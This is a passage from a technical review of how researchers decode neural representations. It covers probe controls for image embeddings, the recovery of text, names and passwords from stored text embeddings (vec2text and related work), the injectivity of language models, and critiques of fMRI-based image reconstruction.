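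Other researchers have questioned the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines, but objects that random labels create a trivial task that is best solved by pure memorisation and does not resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, making it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the embeddings, so anything the probe memorises adds to the total.

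For images, a more useful control may be to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict from a language model's internal states whether it will solve a task. Success depended partly on a state's position in the text, so the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, so they had learned more than position. In photographs, the kind of object is the equivalent of position, since a probe can predict "yellow" by detecting a banana. A probe that relied only on the object would do no better with the real colour labels than with labels shuffled among bananas.

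Running the probe on the network's raw input also helps. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tested whether a probe can recover the camera's viewing direction from PixArt-α, a frozen image generator. On unseen scenes, the mean error was 5.9 degrees from the network's sixth block and 17.8 degrees from its input, so the network had made the direction much easier for the probe to recover.

Probes and decoders can disagree, because each can miss information that z retains. Researchers should therefore check a negative result from one against the other.

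### Scoring every sample

A generative decoder can produce many samples from the same z, and scoring only the best one inflates the result. If an object can have eight equally likely colours and z doesn't record the colour, each sample has a 12.5 per cent chance of being correct, but the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.875¹⁰ = 74 per cent. Researchers who compare the best of ten with 12.5 per cent would wrongly conclude that z records colour. They should score every sample, including failed ones, or apply the same selection to the controls.

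Choosing the sample that looks most like the original photograph can create false matches, because it uses information that z may lack. Shirahama and colleagues instead kept, for each photograph, the image whose embedding was closest to z at any point in the run. This method cannot add information from outside z, so it does not create false matches in the same way. But the chosen images are no longer a random draw from the images compatible with z, so variation among them may understate how much z leaves undetermined.

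### How few studies measure invention

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure invented detail in feature decoders. Neukirch et al. and Shirahama et al. measured how well decoded images match the embedding, and Shirahama et al. also collected human ratings. Neither team counted how many details in a decoded image were wrong, or how often the embedding did not contain enough information to determine them.

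The closest work, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), comes from image restoration and considers a decoder that enlarges a low-resolution image. The test adds or removes a detail in the high-resolution original, but keeps only the part of the change that disappears when the image is shrunk. If the altered image still looks real, the small image doesn't contain enough information for any decoder to determine which version is true. In one example, the change made buildings look more run-down, so the small image did not determine their condition. In another, an attempt to remove a set of houses only blurred them, because most of their structure was visible in the small image. Any decoder whose output matches the small image when shrunk must therefore draw something similar to those houses.

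This method tests what the input determines before anyone judges a decoder. It would be valuable for neural encoders, but they are nonlinear, so no fixed set of image changes leaves their output unchanged. Researchers would have to search for such changes separately for each image, much as Feather and colleagues searched for metamers, while keeping the images realistic.

### One claim from start to finish

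The following protocol combines the controls above to test the claim that "this embedding encodes the object's colour". Its numbers are a reasonable minimum for detecting a clear effect, and a team should set them before looking at any decoded picture.

1. Choose 50 objects that come in many colours, such as mugs, cars and jackets. Render each in red, green, blue and yellow with the same pose, lighting and grey background. This gives 200 images, none of which the decoder has trained on.
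2. Write a program that finds the object in a picture and assigns it to one of the four colours or to "unclear". Test it on the 200 originals.
3. Encode each image, decode its embedding ten times with different noise, and score all 2,000 samples. A sample is a hit if its colour matches the input's. "Unclear" counts as a miss.
4. Shuffle the embeddings among the 200 images and repeat the scoring. The hit rate should fall to about 25 per cent or less. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the procedure.
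5. Train a linear probe for colour on 400 other objects in the same four colours and test it on the 50. As a control, shuffle the colour labels within each object.
6. Train the same decoder on a random copy of the encoder, and a second decoder with different training images on the original encoder. Repeat step 3 with both.
7. Add the correct colour to z as four extra numbers, retrain the decoder, and check that it now draws the right colours.

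The design protects against the decoder prior. If z carries no information about colour, the decoder draws colour c with the same probability q(c) for all four versions of an object. The expected hit rate is then

¼ · [q(red) + q(green) + q(blue) + q(yellow)] ≤ 25%

whatever the prior is. A decoder that paints every car red gets exactly 25 per cent on cars. For the margin of error, the team should assume the worst case, in which all ten samples from an image have the same colour. There are then only 200 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.1 percentage points. A hit rate above about 31 per cent would therefore be unlikely by chance.

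| Result | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| Hit rate well above 31%, and the probe succeeds | Strong evidence for it |
| Hit rate above 31%, but equally high with the random encoder | z records colour, but the encoder need not have learned to do so |
| Hit rate near 25%, but the probe succeeds | z retains colour and the decoder fails to recover it |
| Hit rate near 25% with both decoders, the probe fails, and step 7 succeeds | Evidence against it |
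| Hit rate near 25%, the probe fails, and step 7 fails | No conclusion about z, because the decoder cannot draw colours it is given |

Re-encoding the decoded images can support the result only if the embeddings are sensitive to colour. The team should measure the distance between the embeddings of a red mug and the same mug in blue. If the embeddings of the decoded images are typically further than that from their targets, re-encoding cannot show whether the colour is right.

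The number of samples also limits the choice of decoder. The guided decoder of Shirahama and colleagues took about two and a half hours per image on one GPU, so 2,000 samples would take nearly seven months. A decoder such as RCDM takes a lot of compute to train, but generating each sample afterwards takes far less compute than with the guided decoder.

With a grey background, an embedding that records only the image's overall tint, much as the VICReg model kept a guitar's colours without its shape, would pass every step above. To rule this out, the team should render each of the 50 objects twice more with the colours swapped, for example as a red mug on blue and a blue mug on red. If z records which colours are present but not where they belong, the decoder will draw the mug's colour with the same probabilities for both images, and the hit rate cannot exceed 50 per cent on average. With 100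 images the standard error is 5 points, so a hit rate above 60 per cent would be good evidence that the embedding ties the colour to the object.

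## Recovering texts and faces from stored embeddings

A decoded text is easier to judge than a decoded picture because it either matches the original word for word or it doesn't. Most research on decoding text embeddings comes from privacy researchers. Search systems and chatbots find documents by comparing embeddings, so companies store large numbers of these vectors, often on another firm's servers, and many have assumed that the vectors do not reveal the texts. Researchers test this assumption by trying to reconstruct texts from their embeddings, which is called embedding inversion. They keep the encoder frozen while training the inversion model, so the model is a post-hoc decoder for text, and its successes show how much a single vector retains.

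### From bags of words to exact sentences

According to *ALGEN* (2025), Song and Raghunathan showed in 2020 that a decoder could recover over half of a text's words from its embedding, but not their order. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a language model that wrote whole, coherent sentences from embeddings, similar in meaning to the originals. Later that year, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced vec2text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, and it recovered many short texts exactly.

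vec2text begins with a language model that guesses the text from the embedding. It then runs the guess through the same encoder and compares the resulting vector with the target. A second language model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guessed text, and writes a new guess. This loop can run for 50 rounds. In the strongest version, vec2text tries several corrections in each round and keeps those whose embeddings lie closest to the target, a procedure called beam search. The re-encoding check, which other researchers apply to a finished image, is here part of the decoder.

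One example was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. In the first guess, he was an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right year and profession but the wrong day and town. The third was missing only a comma, which was added in the fourth.

Morris and colleagues also ran the two older methods on the embeddings of an encoder called GTR. Token F1 measures how much the two texts overlap in tokens, the words and word pieces that language models work with. BLEU is also higher when the words are in the right order. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

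| Decoder | Encoder | Tokens in the text | Token F1 | BLEU | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Raghunathan | GTR | 32 | 51 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | GTR | 32 | 47 | 1.0 | 0% |
| vec2text, first guess | GTR | 32 | 67 | 31.9 | 0% |
| vec2text, 50 rounds | GTR | 32 | 97 | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| vec2text, 50 rounds with beam search | GTR | 32 | 99 | 97.3 | 92.0% |
| vec2text, 50 rounds with beam search | OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 | 96 | 83.4 | 60.9% |
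| vec2text, 50 rounds with beam search | OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 | 84 | 55.0 | 8.0% |

Two experiments show that the final text depends on the target vector. Without the embedding of its own guess as input, the corrector recovered only 4.2 per cent of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0 per cent with it. When vec2text started from random tokens, it recovered 50.0 per cent of texts exactly after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6 per cent when it started from a sensible first guess. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results using the published models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, with small differences that they attribute to missing models and data splits.

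### Why an exact match is strong evidence

A decoder that ignored the embedding could still write good English, but it would almost never reproduce the original text. Suppose a language model adapted to the kind of text being recovered guesses each next token correctly with probability 1/4. It would then write a given 32-token text with probability (1/4)³² = 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion.

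Fano's inequality turns a success rate into a minimum amount of retained information. If a decoder has to choose among N equally likely texts and is wrong in a fraction e of cases, then

I(X; Z) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂ N

where h(e) is the entropy of whether the decoder is right. With N = 2⁶⁴ and an error rate of 8 per cent, the embedding must retain at least 64 − 0.4 − 5.1 = 58.5 bits about the text. The formula gives no credit for near-misses, so the true figure is probably higher.

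Recovering a predictable text is much weaker evidence of what an embedding contains. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts exactly, but only 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages and 9.8 per cent of code snippets. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped with the health prompts. They ran no control with shuffled or missing embeddings, so they can't separate the embedding's contribution from that of the decoder's language prior (what it has learned about typical texts). An exact match on a line of unusual code is probably better evidence than one on a standard question. These rates aren't comparable with the 92 per cent above, because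 they come from tests with at most five rounds and no beam search.

The test text must also be new to the decoder. A decoder that had memorised its five million training passages would need only 22 bits from the embedding to pick the right one. Morris and colleagues therefore also tested vec2text on kinds of text it had not trained on. It exactly recovered 66 per cent of short questions from Quora and 26 per cent of clinical notes.

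### Names, numbers and passwords

Near-misses are harder to interpret because the language prior can supply everything that makes them look good. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) decoded short Wikipedia passages from a single internal vector of a language model, taken at the last token. For comparison, they trained vec2text on the same vectors. For a passage about Phil LaMarr, an American actor, voice actor, comedian and writer born in January 1967, vec2text's first guess was about "David A. Smith", an American actor, voice actor and writer born in December 1964. The profession probably came from the vector, but the very common name seems to have come from the prior. The Rep2Text decoder's version was nearly exact, so the vector held much of what vec2text had missed.

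Such mistakes barely lower standard scores. Another passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. vec2text changed this to eight films and the 59th awards, yet its token F1 was 0.91 out of 1. Elaasar and Lopes found the same problem with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. All their prose reconstructions averaged between 87 and 98 out of 100, although the exact-match rates ranged from 8 to 47 per cent.

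Zhao and colleagues measured what the prior achieves alone by training a decoder on vectors paired with unrelated texts. It scored 0.40 on BERTScore and 0.08 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word order, compared with 0.78 and 0.47 for correct pairs. A decoder that had to write each text with its words in reverse order still reached 0.41 on ROUGE-L, although a prior for normal English helps little with that task. The vectors therefore contain a lot about the texts, but average scores can't show which names or numbers are included.

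Clinical notes provide a better test of names. Morris and colleagues used hospital records in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones, so the rest of a note should give few clues to the patient's name. vec2text recovered 89.2 per cent of full names, compared with 10.8 per cent for its first guess. In one case it wrote "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". The wrong surname is rare and shares most of its letters with the right one, so the vector must have held part of the name. Writing "David A. Smith" for "Phil LaMarr" gives no such evidence.

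Passwords are a stronger test of what an embedding stores, since they have no grammar and often little meaning. Seputis and colleagues tested vec2text on passwords from a 2015 leak and report that it recovered a fraction of the hard ones. But a typical example from the data, "lamborghin1", is mostly a car brand, which a prior could help predict. A random string would be the cleanest test, because no prior can predict it. Ten characters drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits contain about 52 bits, and a decoder would have to get all of them from the embedding.

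A reconstruction can also show that an embedding retains a particular detail, even if the rest of the text doesn't match. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) uses a language model to search for texts whose embeddings are close to the target, without training a decoder for each encoder. From the embedding of a passage about the cost of cutting down a 45-foot tree, the method produced a differently worded sentence that kept both the height and the price, $450.

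The effect of the prior is clearer in their last step, where a correction model rewrites the candidate texts without seeing the target embedding. For GTR, this raised token F1 against the original texts from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowered similarity to the target embedding from 93.7 to 87.4 out of 100. The correction model can combine several candidates and has learned how such passages usually read, but by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the original that the candidates lack.

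Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether their reconstructions of emails from the energy company Enron leaked "any information" about the originals. It answered yes for 82 to 92 per cent, depending on the encoder. Leaking any information at all is a low bar, and they did not ask the same question about reconstructions of unrelated emails, so the rate of yes answers expected by chance is unknown.

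### What a failed inversion leaves open

vec2text recovered 92 per cent of texts exactly from GTR embeddings, so these embeddings retain word order for most texts. The earlier decoders of Song and Raghunathan and of Li and colleagues failed to recover that order because of their own limitations, and researchers relying on them could easily have concluded that the embeddings lose it.

vec2text can fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues tested decoders trained on Wikipedia on short clinical summaries. For a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, vec2text's first guess was about a man who was born and died in New York City. On average it recovered 14 per cent of single words in these summaries (ROUGE-1), and their own decoder recovered 37 per cent from the same vectors.

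Noise that makes one inversion method much less accurate can still leave much of a text's content in the embedding. Morris and colleagues added random noise to each number in GTR's embeddings. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the embeddings worked almost as well for search, but vec2text's BLEU fell from 80 to 10. Seputis and colleagues similarly found that rounding the embeddings to eight bits reduced recovery while preserving search quality. But Zhang and colleagues' method reached about the same token F1 on GTR embeddings with noise of 0.01 as on clean ones (53.8 against 54.4). With noise of 0.1, both search and inversion got much worse.

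A small calculation suggests that even exact wording may survive the smaller noise. In the Nabo Gass example, the embeddings of the original text and the version without the comma had a similarity of 0.99 after rounding. GTR's vectors have length 1, so these two were at least 0.1 apart. The noise would make the wrong text look closer only if it moved the original's vector at least 0.05 toward the other one. That is five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million cases. An ideal decoder would also have to rule out every other text, so the calculation doesn't prove that full recovery is possible. But vec2text had trained only on clean embeddings, and it probably did much worse than an ideal decoder would.

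Length is a more serious limit, because the vector stays the same size while the text grows. Longer texts would have fewer exact matches even if the decoder were equally accurate at every token. In the table above, 60.9 per cent exact matches at 32 tokens corresponds to an error rate of about 1.5 per cent per token, if the errors are independent. At that rate, 28 per cent of the 81-token texts would still be perfect, but only 8 per cent were, so the error rate per token had roughly doubled. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of recovered words fell from 0.62 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, and a smaller model reached only 0.30 for 256-token passages. The general topic usually survived even then. These results could mean that the vector runs out of room for detail, but also that long texts are harder to decode.

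### Unique in principle, unreadable in practice

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, approach the question from the other side. They prove that a language model of the usual kind almost certainly gives a different last-token vector to every possible prompt. Such a mapping is called injective. For two different prompts s and s′, they consider

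h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the last-token vector and θ stands for the model's weights. The proof has three steps.

1. The components of the model are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. For any two prompts there is some choice of weights that separates them, so h is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors equal.
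3. Gradient descent with step sizes below 1 can't squeeze a spread-out range of possible weights onto a set with no volume, so training doesn't create collisions.

They also compared the vectors of 100,000 real prompts (about five billion pairs) in six models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions, but the most similar pairs of prompts became harder to tell apart as texts grew longer and as activations were rounded more coarsely.

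The theorem concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers store rounded ones. Last-token vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, have 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number. Identifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are therefore more possible sequences of 7,800 tokens than possible vectors, so some sequences must share a vector. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so two real texts may never share one.

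Even if a text's vector is unique, the text may still be hard to recover from it. Nikolaou and colleagues exactly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, some of them random sequences, but they used GPT-2 Small's internal vectors at every position. Because the earlier tokens were already known, they had to recover only one new token from each vector. They write that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. From that vector, Zhao and colleagues recovered only about half of the words in 16-token passages, even for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in which Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions.

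Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is strictly true, but the theorem also counts differences too small to survive a little noise, and these don't show what an embedding retains in practice.

Their proof also does not cover the encoders that produce most stored embeddings, which often average over positions. The averages for two different texts will usually differ, so the claim in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) that this pooling prevents a one-to-one mapping seems too strong.

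Uniqueness also holds only among real texts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an arbitrary input constructed to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original at all. Feather and colleagues' metamers are the same phenomenon in images.

### Faces and pooled image embeddings

Morris and colleagues cite Vec2Face, a 2020 method by Duong and colleagues, as evidence that faces can be reconstructed from their embeddings. Face-recognition systems store a vector, called a template, for each person. They are trained to produce similar vectors for different photographs of the same person, so a template probably retains little information about lighting, expression or background. A decoder has to invent these details, so it is unlikely to reproduce the original photograph exactly.

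For faces, the closest equivalent of an exact text match is identifying the right person. A separately trained face-recognition system could try to pick that person out of a large collection using only the reconstructed face. If it reliably succeeded among a million people, the template would have to retain about 20 bits about who the person is. Testing with the system that made the template would only repeat the re-encoding check, which an image can pass without looking like the person. The collection should also contain a different photograph of the person from the one used to make the template, so that a match depends on the face and not the lighting.

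When searching for a reconstruction, embedding similarity is a less reliable guide for other images than for text. Among 1,000 reconstructed texts, Morris and colleagues found very few whose embeddings were close to the target but whose wording was far from the original, so a closer embedding usually means a better reconstruction. With CLIP, however, Asperti found that two images that look the same can have quite different embeddings.

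Images also contain far more information to recover than short texts do. At about 15 bits per token, a 32-token text contains at most 480 bits, while a GTR vector of 768 numbers takes up 24,576 bits. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits, as much as a text of 80,000 tokens. Much of the photograph is predictable, so compression shrinks it considerably, but it remains far longer than any text that vec2text has recovered. A pooled image embedding is therefore more like the embedding of a very long text, which preserves the topic but not the wording. A grid of patch vectors is more like a language model's vectors at every position, and decoders reconstruct images from it much more faithfully.

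Researchers can still test for exact recovery in images if they check a small, unpredictable part of the picture. They could photograph cars with random number plates, decode the embeddings, and have a program read the plates. Six random letters and digits contain 31 bits, which a decoder could not guess from what it learned about cars. A correct plate would be strong evidence that the embedding retained it. A wrong but realistic plate would be invented detail, and it would not show whether the embedding had lost the characters or the decoder had failed to recover them.

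## Images reconstructed from brain activity

A brain scan gives a decoder much less information than a stored embedding does. While a person looks at a photograph, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, called voxels, across the visual part of the brain. The voxel readings serve as the embedding, and the brain is an encoder that nobody can retrain. In 2023 several groups connected fMRI scans to image generators and published sharp, lifelike pictures of what people had been looking at. Researchers have since debated how much of those pictures came from the brain activity.

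### From scan to picture

The methods work in two steps. A translator uses the voxel readings to predict latent features, which are vectors that an existing artificial network computes from the photograph or its caption. A generator then turns the predicted features into a picture. Researchers train the translator on pairs of scans and features, but the generator is usually one already trained on images, without any scans.

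In *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) extended a method they had published earlier that year. The original method uses linear regression to predict, from a person's brain activity, the compressed code of the photograph they are viewing in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and the CLIP embedding of its caption. The code gives a rough image, which Stable Diffusion then reworks, guided by the caption embedding. Brain-Diffuser (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023) uses a different autoencoder and generator and also predicts a CLIP embedding of the photograph itself. MindEye (Scotti et al., 2023) replaces the linear regression with neural networks, which learn to place a scan close to the embedding of its own photograph and far from those of others.

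The older comparison method, iCNN (Shen and colleagues, 2019), uses no text. Its translator predicts activations in the intermediate layers of the classifier VGG19 from brain activity, and a search then adjusts an image until its activations match the predicted ones. A pretrained image generator can keep the search close to natural images.

Nearly all the diffusion-based work relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). According to *Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025), eight people each spent up to 40 hours in a scanner looking at photographs from the COCO collection, and saw each photograph for three seconds, up to three times. Researchers typically train on 8,859 photographs per person, test on 982 others, and average the scans from repeated viewings to reduce noise.

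### Success on one dataset, failure on another

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested iCNN, Brain-Diffuser and the original method of Takagi and Nishimoto on NSD and a second dataset, Deeprecon, using one person's scans from each. Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs, and its test set has 50 photographs from categories absent from the training set and 40 artificial shapes. Because Deeprecon had no captions, the team paid crowd workers to write five for each training photograph.

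On NSD, all three methods captured the main content of the photographs, and Brain-Diffuser also captured most of the layout. On Deeprecon, the two diffusion-based methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. They turned simple geometric shapes into realistic images that looked very different. iCNN's reconstructions were faithful to the originals on both datasets.

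Deeprecon has far fewer training photographs, which could explain part of the failure, although iCNN still worked with the same number. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore looked for the cause inside NSD. They mapped the CLIP embeddings of its captions in two dimensions and found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis" could describe. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many resembled a training photograph even in layout.

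They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing photographs, and asked which cluster the translator's predictions for those photographs lay closest to. They also trained a control translator on the same number of photographs, with skiing included. Accuracy on the removed cluster was often 0 per cent, whereas guessing would be right one time in 40. This is the paper's best evidence, because the person, the scanner and the amount of data stayed the same.

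In another test, a predicted feature vector passed if it was closer to the true vector of its own test photograph than to that of any training photograph. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP predictions almost never passed, while iCNN's VGG19 predictions passed fairly often. The test is strict, since for a test photograph of tennis, one similar photograph among the 8,859 in the training set is enough to cause a failure, but it was equally strict for both methods.

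The diffusion-based generators also introduced errors of their own, so even a perfect translator would not have let them recover the original photograph. When the team gave each method the true features of a photograph instead of predictions from a scan, iCNN produced nearly the same photograph, but the diffusion-based methods produced a different picture of the same sort of scene. In Brain-Diffuser, the autoencoder's rough image closely resembled the original, and the CLIP-guided step then made it less similar.

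Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures mostly combine classification into familiar categories with made-up detail from the generator. Their experiments support this well for the two methods they tested. But recognising from a scan that someone is looking at a giraffe still requires information from the brain.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

In their first paper, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and showed the one that scored as most similar to the original. To test what this selection could achieve alone, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's readings independently across the test photographs. Each voxel kept its range of values, but the combined patterns no longer had any connection to the photographs. They then passed the shuffled scans through the trained translators, generated five images each time and kept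 the most similar one. Some of these images still looked like convincing reconstructions.

A rough calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the test photographs divide equally among 40 kinds of scene and a decoder picks a kind at random for each image it generates. The chance that at least one of five images shows the right kind is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or 12 per cent. About 117 of 982 test photographs would then get a match, more than enough to fill a figure. Shirakawa and colleagues show selected examples without a success rate. Their experiment therefore shows that selection can produce convincing results from no signal, but not how much selection helped in the original paper.

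They also explain why such pictures persuade people. Let T mean that a reconstruction is truthful and R that it looks realistic. Bayes' rule gives

P(T | R) = P(R | T) · P(T) / P(R)

Suppose one reconstruction in ten is truthful and 90 per cent of the truthful ones look realistic. If only 1 per cent of the untruthful ones look realistic, as may have been true of older generators, a realistic picture has a 91 per cent chance of being truthful. If 90 per cent of the untruthful ones look realistic too, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a reconstruction picked at random.

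### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the translator's failure on new categories to a property of linear regression. Write the training scans as the rows of a matrix X and their feature vectors as the rows of Y. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights by an amount λ, has the solution W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. For a new scan x, the predicted feature vector is therefore

ŷ = Wᵀx = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

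The prediction is always a weighted sum of the training feature vectors yᵢ, and the scan determines only the weights. The prediction therefore cannot contain a direction outside their span. For example, a feature that responds only to snow will be zero in every prediction if it is zero in every training photograph. The team calls this output dimension collapse. When the training vectors form a few tight clusters, the predictions end up near those clusters, and the generator renders them as realistic pictures of familiar things.

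To check this, the team simulated brain signals from 512-dimensional feature vectors, using a linear mapping with added noise. They trained a ridge regression on vectors from only two clusters and tested it on signals from widely scattered vectors. The predictions stayed close to the training clusters. In another simulation, they varied the number of clusters while holding the training set at 500,000 examples. The regression never identified a new cluster when trained on few clusters, but when trained on many, it identified new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the number needed to fill the space densely grows exponentially. Adding more kinds of scene would therefore help much more than adding photographs of the same 40 kinds.

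Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, showed that collapse doesn't require clusters. If the training set has n photographs and each feature vector has more than n numbers, the predictions cannot fill the feature space. Let y be the true feature vector of a new photograph, and y* the closest vector to it that any weighted sum of training vectors can reach. The squared error then splits into two parts:

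‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − y*‖² + ‖y* − y‖²

Better scans can reduce only the first part. Researchers can compute the second part from the photographs alone, so they can check whether a planned experiment could work before scanning anyone. For Deeprecon, Otsuka and colleagues reduced the training set in steps from 1,200 photographs to 150. The images decoded from y* became noticeably worse, though images decoded from the true features were nearly perfect. Most of the real translator's error came from the second part.

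Sparse translators, such as the one in iCNN, can avoid the restriction because they choose a separate set of voxels for each feature. If each feature depends on only s of d voxels, about s · log(d/s) training pairs can in theory be enough for accurate prediction, or about 280 pairs for 50 relevant voxels out of 14,000. This sparsity assumption is reasonable for features that describe a small part of the image, since many cells in the visual cortex also respond to small parts of the visual field. It is less clearly reasonable for an embedding of a whole caption.

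The proof covers only linear translators with shared inputs. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that nonlinear ones such as MindEye's may be even more prone to collapse, because they fit the training data more closely. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the formula above.

### Scores that need only the category

Most papers in this field report pairwise identification. A computer compares a reconstruction, or its predicted features, with the correct photograph and one other test photograph, and counts a success if the correct one is more similar. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated what a decoder would score if it recovered the category and nothing else. With k equally common categories, and a probability q of success when the two photographs come from different categories, the accuracy is

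Acc = (1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With q = 1, this is 75 per cent for two categories and 95 per cent for ten. Their cluster experiment had the same weakness. Translators that could not identify a removed cluster at all often scored above 50 per cent on pairs.

Takagi and Nishimoto's first method scored 74.3 per cent with features from the classifier Inception v3. With 40 equal categories, a decoder that told different categories apart three times out of four, and guessed between images of the same category, would score 74.4 per cent. The score is therefore no evidence that their method recovered more than the category, though it doesn't prove that it recovered only that.

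### A bottleneck between the brain and the decoder

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the scan a method needs. They added a linear layer that compresses the scan into L numbers, trained it together with the rest of the translator, and repeated this for different values of L. They also estimated what the generator achieves alone by training and running the pipeline on random numbers instead of scans. For an upper limit, they gave the generator the true features of each photograph.

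Brain-Diffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxels. With only 50 numbers, it reached between 75 and 100 per cent of its full performance, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Share of full performance with 50 numbers | Score with random input | Score with true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (similarity as people judge it) | 75% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| CLIP similarity | 95% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SSIM | 100% | 0.15 | 0.3 |
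| Pixel correlation | 89% | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The baselines matter as much as the bottleneck, because pictures made with no brain signal already scored about half of what the generator could achieve with perfect features on SSIM. If the percentages are plain ratios of scores, they include what the generator achieves without the 50 numbers. Mayo and colleagues also found a high baseline in a method that turns scans into text. Its output scored about 0.79 on BERTScore with no brain signal, which fits the finding from text embeddings that text rarely scores low on this measure.

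Mayo and colleagues conclude that the methods use surprisingly little of the brain signal and that the generator's prior supplies many of the details. The random baseline directly supports the point about the prior. The bottleneck result is harder to interpret, because performance could also level off at 50 numbers if a linear layer could extract little more from the scans. Also, 50 numbers do not necessarily hold very little information. At 32 bits each, they could hold 1,600 bits, more than three times as much as a 32-token text, though noise in the scans makes the true amount much smaller.

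Mayo and colleagues also found that brightness and contrast could be recovered from very small bottlenecks and soon stopped improving, while the class of the main object became easier to recover as the bottleneck grew. Most of the weight fell on the outer parts of the early visual cortex, and larger bottlenecks did not draw on new areas. An ideal method would improve steadily as it received more information from the brain, so they recommend that every study report the whole performance curve along with both baselines.

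### Fairer sampling, simple shapes and imagined pictures

Takagi and Nishimoto had changed their selection procedure before the critique appeared. In the 2023 follow-up they again generated five images per photograph, but showed three chosen at random and averaged the scores over all five. They also found that about 7 per cent of the test photographs were in Stable Diffusion's training collection, and leaving these out did not change the accuracy of 74.3 per cent. Predicting a full caption from the scan raised accuracy to 85.8 per cent. The reporting improved, but the score was still pairwise identification on NSD, so the follow-up doesn't answer the objection about categories.

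Test data have changed more slowly. *NeuroFlow* (2026) still relies on NSD scans from four people and the same shared test photographs. But Kneeland and colleagues have built a new test, NSD-Imagery, that includes simple shapes as well as scenes. Participants also imagined pictures they had memorised beforehand. In the scanner they saw only a letter that stood for the picture, so the scan could not contain a response to the picture itself.

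*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on imagined pictures, compiles results from two papers by Kneeland and colleagues. Human raters chose between a reconstruction from the correct scan and one made by the same method from a different scan. Both pictures benefit equally from the generator's prior, so the prior alone can't raise accuracy above 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. MindEye2 is MindEye's successor, and MIRAGE is a newer method designed for imagined pictures.

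| Method | Seen scenes | Seen shapes | Imagined scenes | Imagined shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 87.7 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 73.9 |
| MindEye | 89.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 71.0 |
| MindEye2 | 90.6 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 50.2 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 88.5 | 71.8 | 82.7 | 68.2 |
| iCNN | 73.2 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
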